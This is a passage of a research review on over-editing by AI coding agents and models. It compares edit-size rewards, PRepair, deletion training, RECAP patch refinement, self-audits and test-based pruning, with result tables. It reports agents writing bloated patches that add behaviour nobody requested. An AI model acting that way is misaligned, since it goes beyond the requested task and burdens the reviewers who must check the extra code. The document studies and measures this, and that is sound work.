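A model trained with a reward based only on edit size did nearly as well as one trained with the full reward, repairing 77.5% of programs. Zhu and colleagues attribute this largely to their dataset, in which correct repairs are also minimal. The experiment therefore can't show whether the penalty would discourage large repairs when a fault needs one.

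The preference for small edits carried over to real bugs in another programming language. On single-method Java bugs from Defects4J, training reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's excess from 0.114 to 0.060, and its repair rate hardly changed (7.4% before, 7.0% after). A 14-billion-parameter model's excess fell by about 30%, and its repair rate also changed little. Both models failed on most of the bugs, so this is limited evidence about harder repairs.

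The training may not need to change much of the model. Zhu and colleagues got almost the same excess, 0.051, by training only a small set of added weights. They think this suggests that minimal editing is largely a preference, which a model can learn without new coding skills.

### Why copying minimal fixes generalised badly

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. Zhu and colleagues had a minimal fix for every program, so this seems a natural way to teach minimal editing. They compared it with reinforcement learning and two methods that use the model's own repairs. For those two, the model wrote eight repairs per program, and the researchers kept the ones that passed. The last column shows how much the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming benchmark, changed from 32.6% before training.

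| Training method | Repaired, familiar fault types | Repaired, new fault types | Excess on new types | Change in general coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the reference fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Copy the model's smallest passing repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
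| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

The model that copied reference fixes did best on familiar faults and by far the worst on new ones. The training faults came from a short fixed list, so the model could do well by learning to recognise and reverse each type, which is of little use for other faults. The model's tiny average excess on new faults is misleading because it covers only the repairs that passed.

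In reinforcement learning, the model tries its own repairs instead of copying a given text. Any repair that works and stays small gets a high reward, however the model found the fault. This makes the model less likely to memorise particular corrections, and it probably disturbs the model's other abilities less.

The model in the second row also had supervised training, but it copied its own repairs instead of the reference fixes. It handled new faults about as well as the model trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that the reference fixes caused more of the harm than supervised training itself. It still made larger edits and lost some general coding ability.

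### Penalising size once most attempts succeed

Ke and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with a reward for correctness that ignored the size of the repair. They counted how many repairs were both correct and no larger, in lines, than the reference fix. On Verilog, the pass rate rose from 57.4% to 68.4%, but the share of repairs that met both conditions fell from 36.7% to 8.5%. On Python, the pass rate rose from 86.3% to 89.8%, while that share fell from 60.7% to 47.4%.

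This includes the comparison with an untrained model that the experiment by Zhu and colleagues lacked. In this model, rewarding correctness alone made over-editing worse.

PRepair, the method that Ke and colleagues propose, adds a penalty for size but applies it only when the model is already good at the task. The model makes a group of attempts at the same bug. If too few of them pass, every passing repair earns 1 and every failing one earns 0. Once the share that passes reaches a threshold, a passing repair earns

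reward = 1 − β × σ(z)

Here z is how many standard deviations the repair's edit size is above the average for the correct repairs in the group. The function σ converts z to a number between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the main Python experiment with the 7B model, the threshold was 80% and β was 0.05.

Suppose the model makes ten attempts. If seven pass, all seven earn 1, regardless of size. If nine pass, a repair of average size earns 0.975, one a standard deviation larger earns 0.963, and one a standard deviation smaller earns 0.987. The differences are small, but when every attempt passes, only size makes their rewards differ.

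The threshold is meant to protect correctness. A model that rarely fixes a bug first has to find a repair that works, and a penalty at that stage could lead it to make tiny edits that fail. Under this reward, a correct repair always scores higher than a broken one, which isn't true of Zhu and colleagues' reward. This reward also compares the model's repairs only with each other, not with a reference fix, so developers could use it on any bug with adequate tests.

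| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Python: passed | Python: correct and minimal | Verilog: passed | Verilog: correct and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Trained for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Trained with PRepair | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

The threshold itself may account for little of these large gains. When Ke and colleagues applied the same penalty from the start on the Python tasks, 90.7% of repairs passed and 81.7% were correct and minimal, almost the same as with the threshold. Raising β to 0.25 while keeping the threshold had a larger effect, lowering those figures to 88.8% and 77.9%. For this model, keeping the penalty mild seems to have mattered more than delaying it.

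Smaller edits also made the model faster. Some systems speed up code generation by using the original code as a draft and having the model confirm the parts that stay the same. With this technique, PRepair increased generation speed by up to 15%, while training for correctness alone reduced it by up to 35%.

PRepair was trained and tested on single functions and small hardware modules. Luo and colleagues tried it on whole-project issues from SWE-bench Verified, using the code context that four existing repair systems had collected. It resolved 49 to 102 fewer issues than those systems had. Much of that gap may be due to its small underlying model.

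### Teaching models to delete

A penalty on edit size could make agents even less likely to delete code, since adding a guard can be a smaller edit than deleting the code that needs it. The experiments with edit penalties wouldn't reveal this, because the faults they tested rarely called for large deletions.

Ebrahimi and colleagues changed the training examples instead. In the pilot described earlier, training on a small number of deletion examples reduced how often the model left required deletions undone in CanItDelete tasks, by 13.9 percentage points. But the share of tasks in which it made every required deletion and then deleted too much rose from 10.6% to 16.8%.

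A reward could penalise both missed deletions and excess ones, but Ebrahimi and colleagues tested only the added examples. They also trained just one model each way and averaged three runs per benchmark without reporting how much the runs varied, so small gains such as the 1.4 points on CanItEdit could be noise.

### Rewriting the finished patch

The best coding models are expensive to retrain, and outsiders can't retrain the closed ones at all. Luo and colleagues built a tool called RECAP that leaves the agent as it is and rewrites its patch afterwards. A script collects the issue, the relevant code and the patch. A smaller model, the refiner, then tries to write a more concise patch that fixes the same problem.

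The refiner is a version of Qwen 3.5 27B trained on 5,540 examples. For most of these, a stronger model took a concise developer patch and wrote a bloated version, for instance by adding needless helper functions or handling cases one by one. The refiner learned to recover the concise patch. In some examples, the patch it was given was already concise, to teach it when to change nothing.

The refiner rewrites code, so it can shorten verbose parts of the fix itself. In one case it replaced four nearly identical `if` blocks with a single loop. Removing whole blocks would not have worked, because the fix needed what each one did.

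RECAP has three modes:

- In unconditional mode, the refined patch always replaces the original.
- In judge-guided mode, a language model first assesses the original patch. It sends the patch to the refiner if the patch looks wrong, or if it looks correct but wordy and safe to shorten. Otherwise the original stays.
- In oracle-guided mode, the software tests the refined patch and keeps it only if it passes. If it fails, the original stays.

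The tests covered patches from four systems: Agentless, SWE-agent, Moatless and OpenHands. Together they had resolved 1,300 of 2,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified issues.

| Mode | Average size relative to developers' patches | Working patches broken | Failing patches repaired | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | +242% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Unconditional | +4% | 93 | 121 | +28 |
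| Judge-guided | +10% | 74 | 107 | +33 |
| Oracle-guided | +19% | 0 | 115 | +115 |

Unconditional refinement made patches much shorter and slightly increased the net number of resolved issues, but it also broke 93 working fixes, about 7% of the total. The judge prevented only some of this damage.

The oracle-guided results look best, but they overstate what a user could expect. This mode chooses between two patches with the same tests the benchmark uses to score the choice, so the score cannot fall. A user with a new bug has only the project's existing tests and whatever tests the agent wrote.

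Luo and colleagues see the repaired failures as evidence that verbose code had stopped patches from working. That may be true of some, but the refiner also sees the issue and the code, so it effectively gets a second attempt at the task. They did not test how many of these issues the refiner could have solved without seeing the first patch.

Some of the reduction may also be unwelcome, because the refiner may have learned to drop the agents' tests. It learned from developer patches that SWE-bench stores without their tests. The average reduction depends heavily on SWE-agent, whose patches went from 691% larger than the developers' to 25% larger. Agentless's patches went from 18% larger to 10% smaller.

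Prompting a strong model to shorten the patches was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the same information as the refiner, lost 29 to 44 resolved issues per system.

The training needed two stages, and the first made the refiner worse at keeping fixes intact. With the untrained Qwen model, an average of 293 issues per system stayed resolved. After supervised fine-tuning, the model wrote shorter patches, but only 276 issues stayed resolved. A second stage, which trained it to prefer the developers' patches over its own, raised the average to 332. Luo and colleagues say this stage taught the model to cut less by showing it examples where it had cut too much. But they also describe the rejected patches as larger than the developers', so it isn't clear why this stage helped so much.

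### Stopping early and self-audits

Goel and colleagues tested other ways to trim patches, using runs in which Copilot CLI had solved SWE-bench Verified issues. The simplest is to stop the agent as soon as its own tests pass. The agent had kept editing after that point in 3,035 runs, and the researchers recovered and graded the earlier patch for 3,031 of them.

Stopping early would have made little difference to the patches. The earlier patches contained 7,269 blocks of code, compared with 7,419 in the final ones, and their average necessity precision (the share of blocks that are needed) was 0.710, compared with 0.700. Most later edits either affected only tests, documentation and configuration or cancelled each other out. Some later edits were necessary, because the earlier patches failed the benchmark's tests in 2.7% of cases.

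A self-audit asks the model to review its own work. The researchers showed each finished patch to the model that had written it, or to a close relative, along with the issue. The model had to justify every block and drop any it could not justify. Two figures summarise the results:

precision = unneeded blocks removed / all blocks removed

recall = unneeded blocks removed / all unneeded blocks

The researchers used the stricter oracle described earlier to decide which code blocks were needed. The models dropped 1,238 of 13,729 blocks, and 813 of the dropped blocks were unneeded, a precision of 65.7%. Those 813 were 35.5% of all the unneeded blocks (the recall). After the audit, 98.2% of the patches still passed.

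The models could sometimes recognise behaviour that nobody had asked for. Of the blocks that the benchmark's tests didn't need, they dropped 40.5% of those that added behaviour missing from the developers' version, but only 14.7% of those that matched it. They still kept most of the unrequested behaviour, perhaps because it is easy to find a plausible reason for an extra check.

### Removing code that the tests don't need

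Test-based pruning uses test results, not the model's judgment, to decide which parts of a patch to keep. The software undoes one block of the patch and runs the available tests. If they pass, it leaves the block out and moves on to the next. It never removes the last remaining block.

The following example shows how this can go wrong. An issue asks for `parse_date` to return `None` when a date is blank, whether the text is empty or contains only spaces. At present the function raises an error in both cases. The agent submits this version, with its three additions marked:

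```python
def parse_date(text):
    text = text.strip()              # block A
    order = ("year", "month", "day")
    sep = "-"
    if text == "":                   # block B
        return None                  # block B
    numbers = [int(n) for n in text.split(sep)]
    parts = dict(zip(order, numbers))
    log.debug("parsed %s", parts)    # block C
    return date(**parts)
```

The project already has a test for an ordinary date. The agent has added one that checks that an empty string returns `None`. Pruning then proceeds as follows:

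| Block undone | Tests | Decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: remove surrounding spaces | pass | remove | keep |
| B: return `None` for empty text | fail | keep | keep |
| C: write a debugging message | pass | remove | remove |

The pruned function passes both tests, but it again raises an error when the text contains only spaces. Without block A, those spaces never become the empty string that block B checks for. The agent had written the right code but had not tested all of it, so pruning removed part of the fix. It removed two blocks in total, one of them correctly, for a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%.

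If pruning used only the project's original test, which doesn't involve a blank date, it would remove block A and then block B. It would keep block C as the last remaining block, so the patch would write a debugging message without fixing anything.

Goel and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. Pruning with both the agent's tests and the project's existing tests removed 67.3% of the unneeded code, nearly twice as much as the self-audit. But its precision was 46.3%, so more than half of the blocks it removed were needed. Most of those needed blocks produced behaviour that neither set of tests covered. Precision was 39.6% with the agent's tests alone and 22.0% with the existing tests alone.

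After pruning with both sets, 89.1% of the patches still passed the benchmark's tests. This rate makes pruning look safer than it is, because pruning could not change the 1,468 of 2,495 patches that had only one block of code. All the failures must therefore be among the other 1,027 patches, about 26% of which broke.

Pruning was also impossible for most patches. Of the 6,724 that the researchers considered, 3,777 came from runs with no test command that the software could extract and rerun on its own. For another 450, the agent's tests did not pass consistently on the finished patch.

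Removing only the blocks that both pruning and the self-audit rejected was much safer. On the 2,344 patches with both results, 98.3% still passed and precision was 67.7%, but recall fell to 27.1%. It may be better to show the pruning results to a reviewer as suggestions. The reviewer could then restore block A, or notice that the spaces need a test.

### Gains and losses compared

The methods in this table were tested on different models and tasks, and the studies measured different things, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared directly.

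| Method | Gain | Loss or limit | Setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation clause | Excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the pass rate rose 2.3 points | Two-thirds of the excess remained | 50 model settings, short Python functions |
| Reinforcement learning with an edit penalty | Excess was 0.050, against 0.189 when trained for correctness only | Needs a known fix for each training task | Qwen3-4B, injected faults |
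| PRepair | Correct and minimal Python repairs rose from 60.7% to 81.6% | A stronger penalty lowered the pass rate | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, single functions |
| Deletion examples | Tasks with required deletions left undone fell from 80.4% to 66.5% | Over-deletion rose from 10.6% to 16.8% of tasks | One 7B model, deletion-only tasks |
| RECAP, unconditional | Average patch size fell from 242% to 4% above the developers' | Broke 93 of 1,300 working patches, though it repaired 121 others | Four repair systems, SWE-bench Verified |
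| Stopping at the first passing run | Necessity precision rose from 0.700 to 0.710 | 2.7% of patches failed | 3,031 Copilot CLI patches |
| Self-audit | Removed 35.5% of unneeded code | 34.3% of removed blocks were needed, and 1.8% of patches failed | 6,345 Copilot CLI patches |
| Test-based pruning | Removed 67.3% of unneeded code | 53.7% of removed blocks were needed, and 10.9% of patches failed | 2,495 Copilot CLI patches |
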